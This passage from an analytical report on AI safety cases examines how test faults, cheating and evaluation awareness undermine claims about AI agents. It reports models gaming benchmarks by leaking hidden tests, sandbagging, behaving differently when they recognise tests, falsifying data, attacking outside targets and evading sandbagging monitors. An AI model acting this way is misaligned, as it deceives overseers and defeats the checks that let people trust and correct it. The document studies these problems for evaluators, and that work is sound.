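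A stopping rule can also guard against relying on a bad test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) first ran its test on a published model already known to be misaligned. If the test had found misaligned answers less than 15% of the time, the researchers would have stopped before the main experiment. It found them 24% of the time, so they went ahead. The coding company could similarly require its test to catch a deliberately reckless agent before it counts any other agent's clean record.

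The company should keep a log of every checkpoint it tested and every evaluation it started, including those it abandoned. For each one, the log should record the result, who saw it, and what the company changed in response. A reviewer could then tell whether 3,000 clean sessions came from the first agent on the first try, from the sixth independent design, or from one agent on its tenth run.

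## Passes produced by faulty or narrow tests

A flaw in the test can make a pass worthless even when the agent passed on its first attempt and nothing was hidden from the reviewer. A test artefact is a feature of the test, rather than of the system, that produces the result. The dead network described earlier is an extreme case, since every agent would have left clean logs on it. Most artefacts invalidate only some of the tasks, which makes them harder to notice.

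Artefacts can push a score up or down, and which direction is harmful depends on the safety claim. An inability argument needs a low score, so anything that stops a capable model from succeeding makes the argument look stronger. Other claims need a high score. For example, a control argument may depend on an AI monitor that spots misuse, and a monitor that has seen the test questions before will look better than it is.

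| Artefact | Effect on the capability score | Claim that looks stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that nobody can solve | Lowers it | The model can't do this |
| Graders that reject correct work | Lowers it | The model can't do this |
| Missing or broken tools | Lowers it | The model can't do this |
| Too little effort to draw out the capability | Lowers it | The model can't do this |
| Graders that accept incomplete work | Raises it | The system does its job reliably |
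| Test questions in the training data | Raises it | The system does its job reliably |
| Wording that changes the result | Either | Either |

The coding company counts unauthorised actions, so it also hopes for a low number. Broken tools help keep that number low, just as they help an inability argument, because an agent can't misuse a connection that doesn't work.

### Tasks that capable models fail

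In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems chosen from a larger set that engineers had screened for faults. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug and the surrounding code, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models' limits or to faults in the problems.

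OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests rejected correct fixes over details the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. Another 5.1% had other faults.

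The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 struggled with. But 82 problems are 16% of the full benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. If a developer had decided to treat a model as dangerous once it scored 85%, no model could have reached that threshold by skill alone.

τ-Bench Airline, a customer service test in which an agent deals with a simulated airline customer while following a written policy, had even more faults. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 25 of its 50 tasks, including policies that contradicted the answer key and mistakes in the simulated database. Across 13 models, agents completed an average of 20.8% of tasks in all five runs, or 40.0% when the faulty tasks were excluded. Those figures imply that agents completed fewer than 2% of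 the faulty tasks in all five runs.

Smaller faults can also lower a model's score. Kirgis and colleagues collected published cases in which a scoring bug understated one model's performance by 16% and an overly strict grader understated another's by 17%. In some evaluations, tool errors accounted for more than half of all failures, and supplying missing tools often improved performance by over 10%. Refusals can lower a score too. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model that refused about 30% of its tasks by submitting the refusal as its answer. A grader would count each refusal as a failure, but an attacker who got around the refusals might find that the model could do the tasks.

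*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises evaluators who see 0% success over many trials to suspect a broken task or grader before concluding that the model is incapable. In an inability argument, 0% is the result the developer hopes for and looks like the strongest pass, so evaluators should check it first.

### How hard the evaluators tried

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Too little of it can make a dangerous model look harmless. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On a cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the weaknesses of one common type. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and feeds the results back to it, and the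 model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

That model is old, but the problem remains. Kirgis and colleagues cite 2026 research in which cyberattack agents kept improving as the amount of text they were allowed to read and write grew by orders of magnitude. A test with a fixed limit therefore measures an agent's ability only at that limit, and an attacker with more money can raise the limit and get better results.

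Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. They make a partial exception for misuse, where evaluators need only be better than attackers at drawing out the capability. Evaluators may have an advantage because they can use versions of the model without safety training and can train it specifically for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if somebody steals the model. When a model acts on its own, evaluators have no human attacker to outperform, and the model might use abilities that no evaluator found.

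A low score cannot prove an upper bound on a model's capabilities, but it is better evidence after months of skilled effort than after an afternoon, because the longer test would be more likely to reveal a dangerous model. A safety case should therefore report how much effort the evaluators made and whether their last improvements still raised the score. If doubling the resources allowed raised the score from 10% to 20%, the evaluators stopped too soon.

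### High scores without the skill

OpenAI also found evidence that SWE-bench Verified overstated what models could do. The benchmark draws on public code, which developers also use to train models. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from the software's later release notes.

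The benchmark had faults that lowered scores and faults that raised them, and there is no reason to think that they cancel out. A developer should worry about the strict tests if it argues that its model is a weak programmer, and about the memorised answers if it argues that the model is a good one.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents supervised by humans put the figure at 4.1%.

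The best models had reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of its tasks are broken, those models must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lax tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

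Mohl and colleagues found similar shortcuts in CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce the results of published research by running the original code. The answer was often written in the code that draws the figures, so an agent could read it without running anything. Agents also guessed that a statistical result was "<0.05", which is likely to be right for a scientific paper. Yet the benchmark marked "light blue" wrong when the expected answer was "blue".

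### Narrow tests and wording

A test can work perfectly and still cover too little. On the sound half of τ-Bench Airline, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed about the same share of tasks reliably. But on 13 tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy, GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Real customers will learn to press, so the overall score is a poor guide to how the two models would behave in deployment.

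Wording can matter just as much. In the emergent misalignment experiments discussed earlier, asking for answers as code revealed misbehaviour that almost never appeared in answers to the standard questions. An ambiguous instruction can also make a model look worse, by leading it to do something it would have avoided if the instruction had been clear.

### The Lucky Passes of AgentLens

Some evaluators look for weak passes by examining how the agent worked. *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,815 attempts by eight models at 47 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 1,136 attempts that passed, it classed 122 (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes".

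The software labels each step of an attempt as exploring the code, changing it, checking the change, or organising the work. It then merges several other successful attempts at the same problem into a map of known routes to a solution. An attempt scores well if it follows much of a known route and moves sensibly from exploring to changing to checking. It loses points for doubling back and for blindly repeating a failed step. A pass that scores below 47 out of 100 is called a Lucky Pass.

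| Cause | Lucky Passes | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | Made repeated, poorly planned attempts until one worked |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | Fixed part of the problem, and the tests missed the rest |
| No checking | 19 | Made a quick change and never tested it |
| Unusual route | 15 | Used a valid approach that few other attempts had used |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Wandered through the code for a very long time |

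Lucky Passes made up 0.5% of the passes by Claude Opus 4.5, 18.7% of those by its successor, Opus 4.6, and 23.2% of those by GPT-4.1. Opus 4.6 was especially prone to skipping the checks, while GPT-4.1 produced most of the brute-force passes. Ten problems accounted for 63% of all the Lucky Passes.

These figures depend on what the researchers count as good work. The 15 unusual but valid solutions hardly count as lucky, and without them the overall rate falls to 9.4%. The cut-off of 47 comes from a related score that separates passes from failures only moderately well, since a passing attempt outscores a failing one about 77% of the time. All the attempts used the same scaffolding, and the results might differ with another.

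A Lucky Pass, as Sahoo and colleagues use the term, overstates a model's capability, while a lucky pass in a safety case overstates its safety. The two can conflict, because a Lucky Pass on a dangerous task would make the model look more dangerous than it is. When safety depends on competent work, however, a Lucky Pass overstates both capability and safety. For example, an agent that repairs code by trial and error may be tolerable on a copy of a program but not on a hospital's live database, where an error could be permanent.

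### One model, three measurements

In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure the capability of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could not settle on a number. METR usually measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

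METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as any attempt to exploit a bug in the test or use a forbidden strategy. On one task, the model hid code in an early submission to reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depended almost entirely on how these attempts were scored.

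| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Each rule for scoring these attempts depends on an assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as failure assumes that it couldn't have, which nobody tested, and gives the figure most favourable to an inability argument. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

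METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on other test results supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion is reasonable, but a direct measurement would support it better, because one model can be an exception to a trend. METR was right to publish all three figures, because a reader given only "11.3 hours" would have thought the model about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which was several months older.

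Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a trick that works only on the benchmark predicts little. Some people would still count the pass as a success and the shortcut as a sign of capability. Their view is more convincing for tests of dangerous capability, since a model that breaks into the answer key has shown some skill at breaking in. The cheating is also evidence about trustworthiness. If the coding company's agent stole hidden files to finish its work, the company could hardly expect it to respect other people's systems.

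### Checking a suspect pass

The first check is to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. The company can work out how many to read with the formula for clean tests. If a fault affects a fraction f of the sessions and the reader notices a fraction s of the faulty ones, the number of transcripts without a noticed fault that rules out f with 95% confidence is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − fs)

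Mohl and colleagues set f at 5% and assumed that people notice 80% of faults and AI scanners 50%, so the company would need about 75 transcripts if people read them and 120 if scanners do. The scanners they built were sometimes much worse. One noticed only about 17% of tool failures in a small sample, and at that rate the company would need to scan about 350 transcripts. Scanners also raised many false alarms, so people had to check what they flagged.

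If a fault affects 5% of sessions, the company has to find out what triggers it as well as how common it is. If the fault occurred at random, the company would still have 2,850 good sessions, and its upper bound on the rate of unauthorised actions would rise only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 950. But if the fault occurred precisely when the agent contacted an outside system, even a handful of faulty sessions could have hidden every violation.

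Mohl and colleagues note that transcript scanners can't detect problems in the scoring or the test environment that leave no trace in the transcript. To find these, the company needs a positive control, which is a run on something already known to have the capability or commit the violation. If the test misses the capability or violation in that run, the test is broken.

Different controls check different parts of a test. In a capability test, evaluators can submit a reference solution, which should pass. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* lists failing reference solutions among the common signs of a broken task. A reference solution checks the grader but not whether the model had working tools. Evaluators can check both by taking a model already known to have the skill and running it through the whole test in the same way as the model being tested. The coding company needs both controls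 suggested earlier, because the script tests only the logs, while the reckless agent also tests whether the scenarios offer any temptation.

One successful control isn't enough. If the logs detect ten planted violations out of ten, the 95% lower bound on their detection rate is only 74%. At that rate, the company's upper bound would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 740. Showing a detection rate of at least 95% with the same confidence would take 59 detections out of 59. The planted violations also need to resemble real ones, because logs that detect a crude script may miss a subtler agent.

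The company should then vary the wording, the tools and the time limit, since a pass that survives these changes is less likely to be an artefact of the test. If the results vary widely, the safety case should use the one least favourable to its claim, unless the company can show that customers will never create the conditions that produced it.

If the company can fix the fault, it should fix it and rerun every session the fault could have affected, counting this as another attempt under its stopping rule. If it can't rerun them, it can drop the whole affected group and recalculate the bound from the rest. If it can't tell which sessions were affected, or if the positive control failed, it should void the result. A void result is neither a pass nor a failure, and the company's confidence goes back to what it was before the test.

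### Auditing passes and failures alike

Repairs of this kind can also become a way of selecting results. A developer who searches for faults only after a bad result will find some, because most tests have faults, and will gradually remove the evidence against its claim. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that a model had often failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict but not ones that were too lax. Kirgis and colleagues also began with tasks that nearly every agent failed. Removing such tasks raises the average score whether or not they are faulty, so their case depends on having checked each task by hand.

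Suppose the coding agent took three unauthorised actions in 3,000 sessions. The company finds that all three sessions used an instruction that was unclear about which systems the agent could use. It drops those sessions and reports 2,997 clean ones, with an upper bound of 1 in 1,000. But the same instruction appeared in 600 sessions, and the company has kept the 597 in which nothing went wrong. If the instruction is a fault, the company should drop all 600, which leaves 2,400 sessions and a bound of about 1 in 800. If customers also write unclear instructions, it isn't a fault, so the three actions count and the bound is about 1 in 390.

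The remedy is to apply the same audit to passes and failures. OpenAI moved towards this in its second audit, which aimed to check both that failures were real and that successes were complete solutions. For each benchmark, Mohl and colleagues had people review up to 25 transcripts that the scanners had flagged and up to 25 that they had not. They then weighted the results to estimate how many faults the scanners had missed. It also helps if the auditors don't know the original grade. Kirgis and colleagues withheld it from their AI judges, who saw only the agent's work and the answer key.

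Full audits are expensive, so a company can't examine 3,000 transcripts as closely as it examines three alarming ones, but it can give a random sample of the clean ones the same scrutiny. It can also write its rules for voiding a session before anybody sees the results. The rules should name kinds of fault, so that when a fault is found in one session, the same rule applies to every similar session. The company should also publish the result with and without the voided sessions, as METR did for the attempts at cheating.

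### Assumptions to declare

No audit removes every assumption. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model they name three:

- The evaluators have considered every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks could not succeed at the dangerous task by some other route.
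- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full relevant capability.

A developer who uses today's tests to argue that the next model will be safe has to make further assumptions. One is that warning signs will appear before the dangerous capability does, early enough for the next round of tests to catch them. The developer also has to track everything that could make the model more capable, including better training methods.

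The coding company would declare more specific assumptions, such as that its scenarios give the agent realistic reasons to contact outside systems and that its logs record nearly every contact. It can support both with positive controls. It would be harder to support the assumption that customers won't connect the agent to tools that weren't in the test, and the company might have to restrict which tools the agent works with.

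Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to halt development if a developer can't justify its assumptions. This is a severe penalty because they think developers can't currently justify many of them. Their more modest rule, that without a justification a result applies only to the specific tests that produced it, is easier to accept. They consider the elicitation assumption especially hard to justify for a model that might cause harm on its own, partly because it could underperform on purpose.

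## Passes by models that recognise the test

Audits can find faulty tests, and extra sessions reduce the role of chance, but neither helps much against a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them than in deployment.

Suppose an unsafe model recognises 95% of its tests and behaves well in all of those. In the other 5% it misbehaves 20% of the time, so it fails

0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

or 1% of its tests. If it never mistakes real work for a test, it misbehaves in 20% of real sessions, 20 times as often as in testing. After 1,000 tests with 10 failures, the developer's 95% interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. After 100,000 tests with 1,000 failures, it would run from 0.94% to 1.06%. The extra tests have only made the developer surer of a figure that is wrong by a factor of 20.

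The coding company would catch a model this crude, because the model would fail about 30 of the 3,000 sessions. But the company's clean record is weaker evidence if the agent recognised some of the sessions as tests, since only the sessions it didn't recognise show how it behaves at work.

| Share of sessions the agent recognises | Sessions that still count | 95% upper bound on its failure rate at work |
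|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 150 | 2.0% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |
| All | 0 | No bound |

At 95% recognition, the company would need about 600,000 clean sessions to support its limit of 1 in 10,000, instead of 29,956.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the agent is equally likely to recognise any session as a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the clues that capable models notice, including an obstacle that seems designed to test a particular behaviour. So the sessions with a real temptation are probably the easiest to recognise as tests. The 150 sessions that the agent took for real work might all be routine bug fixes, in which even a reckless agent would have left other people's systems alone.

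### Recognising, acting and sandbagging

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, makes the result misleading only if the model behaves differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues which found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently.

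An unsafe model passes a test of conduct, like the coding company's, by behaving better than usual, but it passes a test of dangerous capability by sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse. A model can sandbag without having to recognise the test, because its instructions may say it is being tested or a person may tell it to underperform. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 report in which Anthropic considers both human instruction and the model's own choice as causes of sandbagging. Anthropic suggests that a misaligned model might underperform to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce how closely it is monitored.

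OpenAI now often measures metagaming, which is broader than recognising a test. OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya introduced the term in March 2026 for reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or monitored, when that information lies outside the task itself. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, for instance by following an instruction only because a monitor might catch it if it didn't. It can also be wrong about what the grader rewards.

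### How researchers measure recognition

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises tests is to show it transcripts and ask which ones came from tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), found that the best models did better than chance but worse than a simple human baseline. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures both how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable each benchmark is. Developers can use the second measurement to find which of their tests are easiest to recognise.

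A model can still suspect that it is being tested after being told that it is dealing with real users. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still gave "evaluation" a probability of 15% to 55%. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised the probability further.

A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so evaluators also read its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test". These remarks reveal some recognition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam makes them in tests and in real use, but warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

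*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from real ones. The probe scored above 0.7 on all six models, where guessing would score 0.5. So a model may represent the difference internally without mentioning it. However, the probe could be responding to incidental differences in wording between the two sets of prompts, and a good score doesn't show that the model uses the distinction.

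To find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that recognition and see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in a 2025 study of covert actions, such as lying or withholding information. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, models took more covert actions when the researchers removed test awareness from their reasoning and fewer when the researchers added it.

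Other results are less consistent. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. This gap may arise because the most obviously dangerous tasks are both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to refuse, rather than because the model behaves better when observed. The researchers saw no systematic effect of suspecting a test on outcomes. In one run the model reasoned that the correct response might be to refuse, then decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

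### From 2% to 20.6%

The study by OpenAI and Apollo produced the best-known evidence that recognition of tests grows during training. OpenAI's o3 was trained partly by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for solving hard tasks, and the researchers compared versions from early and late in one stretch of this training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stretch came before any safety training and included no alignment tests, so the model had not learned to recognise the tests by practising on them.

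The model's behaviour did not improve as it mentioned tests more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, who examined the same run more closely, report that misaligned actions stayed about as common or became more common in many of the tests. Longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase in mentions, since metagaming also rose in a test where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed.

The same study tried to train models out of covert behaviour by teaching them to reason about written rules against it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But an Apollo talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that some of this training at least doubled evaluation awareness, which OpenAI acknowledged might confound the results. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore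 be limited to tests, and the published figures don't show how much.

A later fall in stated awareness can be just as hard to interpret. In one of the tests, an agent has to record readings above a permitted level and is under pressure to falsify them. Between the late training version and the released o3, metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had stopped putting its metagaming into words.

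### What later system cards report

By September 2026, models mentioned being evaluated often enough to undermine some outside evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a three-day evaluation by Apollo. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 10,000 runs, the 95% interval is narrow, from about 0.11% to 0.27%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

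According to Ivanov's *shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Apollo had earlier given evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Recognition also makes failures harder to interpret. AISI placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, these failures are weaker evidence of how it would behave in real work. But AISI notes that, in earlier security incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated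 before going out of scope. A model that makes this mistake may do real damage because it assumes nothing is at stake.

The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Thezvi infers that later versions will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. The figures don't establish that, but it is a sensible working assumption for a safety case because the developer has the burden of showing otherwise.

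### Models that behave worse in tests

In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI found the opposite of the pattern suggested above, in which models behave well when they suspect a test and worse when they don't. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour in a test called Respecting Warnings with their behaviour in similar situations from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In the test, an agent doing office work runs into a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and passes if it doesn't try to get around it.

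All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They said they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

The explanation may be what the models thought the test was about. When a model correctly guessed that it had to respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that it had to resist prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that an agent reads), it succeeded only 22.8% of the time. A model looking for planted instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it. But the guesses were not randomly assigned, so confusing cases may have caused both the wrong guess and the failure.

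*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a gap in the more familiar direction. peralice gave Anthropic's models a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, then added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the model's behaviour. With the added line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

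The two results are compatible if models try to do what they think the grader wants. Telling Fable 5.2 that the test measured behaviour made the right answer fairly obvious, whereas some of OpenAI's models guessed wrong about what the grader wanted. OpenAI's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested this idea by training a model on invented documents. These taught it either that graders reward finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The model's honesty in alignment tests depended on which of the two it thought the grader rewarded.

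A developer therefore can't assume that evaluation awareness always improves its model's score, or that a poor score is a cautious estimate. The November study covered one test in mostly low-stakes situations, with only approximate matches between test and real cases. The gap could reverse in a test whose purpose is easier to guess or whose stakes are higher. Still, models that scored better on the test tended to do better in real use, so a company could cite such a test to argue that a new agent is safer than the last one, but not to support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

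### Realistic tests and real use

The obvious remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts and backed them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which has a new model continue real past conversations, also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports metagaming in 62% to 76% of samples from ordinary alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real traffic.

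OpenAI warns, however, that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that a model may recognise even a task taken from real use as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. The coding company would have to check its scenarios again with each new agent. It would also need some measure of whether the agent recognises the test besides the agent's own remarks. Otherwise, it might conclude that a test had become more realistic when the agent had only become less likely to mention being tested.

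The staged release suggested earlier avoids the problem of artificial scenarios and is suited to finding common, minor failures. It is a bad way to learn about failures that would be disastrous the first time, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. Monitors can miss misbehaviour, and when safeguards block an action, the company can't see what the agent would have done next. An agent that behaves well only because it expects monitoring would also leave a clean record for as long as it expected it.

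### Drawing out hidden capability

Evaluators worried about sandbagging can train the model to do its best. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify them. Better prompts were unreliable, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out the sandbagging models' full performance.

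The training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This hardly matters for an inability argument, where the developer should use the score after training because an attacker who stole the model could train it too. A bigger limitation is that the red team had created the underperformance deliberately, and a model that learned to underperform without such training might be harder to correct. Evaluators also need a correct demonstration, which they may not have for a task that no human can do.

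Changing the incentive can also expose sandbagging. In one version of an OpenAI test, the instructions say that scoring above a certain level will block the model's deployment. In the other, scoring below that level will block it. During o3's training, reasoning about the test increased only in the first version, which rewards underperformance. This suggests that the incentive mattered, not just the mention of a test. The released o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8% of runs of the first version.

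Neither remedy helps the coding company much. Training the agent to show its full skill reveals what it can do, but the company needs to know what it will choose to do. Training it on examples of good conduct instead changes the behaviour the company wanted to measure.

### Reading and altering the model's internals

A method that directly changes whether the model recognises the test would suit the company better. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal activity during a test, it behaved as it did with real users. If this worked reliably on ordinary models, evaluators could run the same 3,000 sessions with and without the adjustment and compare the results.

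Suppressing a model's recognition of the test is for now mainly a proof of concept. The researchers had built the difference in behaviour into their model and knew how it behaved with real users, so they could tell when the adjustment had worked. With an ordinary model, evaluators might suppress only part of the recognition, or disturb something else that affects behaviour. They also need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Probes for deception have a similar weakness. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), they vary from model to model and generalise poorly across different kinds of deception.

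Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming less dependable. Astra could underperform on tests without alerting monitors built to detect sandbagging when OpenAI instructed it to. Finding no sign of sandbagging in Astra's reasoning therefore can't rule it out, although the result doesn't show that Astra sandbags without instruction. Developers also can't safely fix this by penalising any mention of tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that doing so may only teach a model to hide the reasoning, much as some models in Cundy and Gleave's experiment learned to evade a lie detector.

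### What a safety case may claim

A developer that can't rule out that its model recognised a test can still report what it observed. Suppose the coding agent's reasoning mentioned a test in 1,200 of its 3,000 clean sessions. The developer should give the upper bound based only on the other 1,800, which is about 1 in 600, and add that the bound would be weaker still if the agent recognised the test in some of those sessions without mentioning it. It shouldn't call 1 in 600 a bound on the failure rate in real use unless it has independent grounds for thinking that the agent believed those 1,800 sessions were real, and that they were as tempting as the 1,200 it set aside.

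The positive control described earlier also has to be harder to catch. An agent that misbehaves everywhere would show only that the test catches reckless agents. The company needs to train an agent that misbehaves only when it finds no sign of a test, and then check whether the test sessions expose it. If they don't, a clean record is almost no evidence that a model isn't this kind of agent. Even if they do, a more capable agent might spot clues that this one missed.

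Without such evidence, the company should give its test sessions little or no weight as evidence of trustworthiness and rely on another argument. Anthropic says it intends to keep parallel lines of argument for this reason. The coding company's best alternative is a control argument based on network restrictions, which stop an unauthorised connection whether or not the agent believes it is in a test. The company would have to test the restrictions with skilled attackers, or with a model it has good reason to think is trying hard, because a sandbagging attacker would make them look stronger than they are. An inability argument needs its own evidence against sandbagging, and outside reviewers criticised Google DeepMind for not ruling out sandbagging in a safety case about scheming.

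A sudden improvement is a reason for suspicion as well as relief. After catching GPT-5.6 Sol cheating openly, METR said the openness was reassuring in one respect, because more serious problems would probably show up too. It added that far fewer visible failures in future models could worry it more, since the models might have learned to evade detection (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*). If the coding company's last agent failed 30 sessions and the new one fails none, the company should be able to identify the change in training that explains the improvement and show that the improvement also appears in customers' sessions.

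## Combining the doubts in a whole argument

The coding company now has separate doubts about its statistics, its logs, its scenarios and whether its agent recognises tests. A regulator has to decide how much confidence to place in the top-level claim given all of these doubts together. In the calculations below, doubt in a claim is one minus confidence in it, so 95% confidence means 5% doubt.

### Adding and multiplying

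Suppose an argument needs every one of its parts to be true. It breaks only if at least one part is false, and the chance of that can't be greater than the sum of the chances for each part. This gives the sum-of-doubts rule:

doubt in the top-level claim ≤ doubt in part 1 + doubt in part 2 + … + doubt in part n

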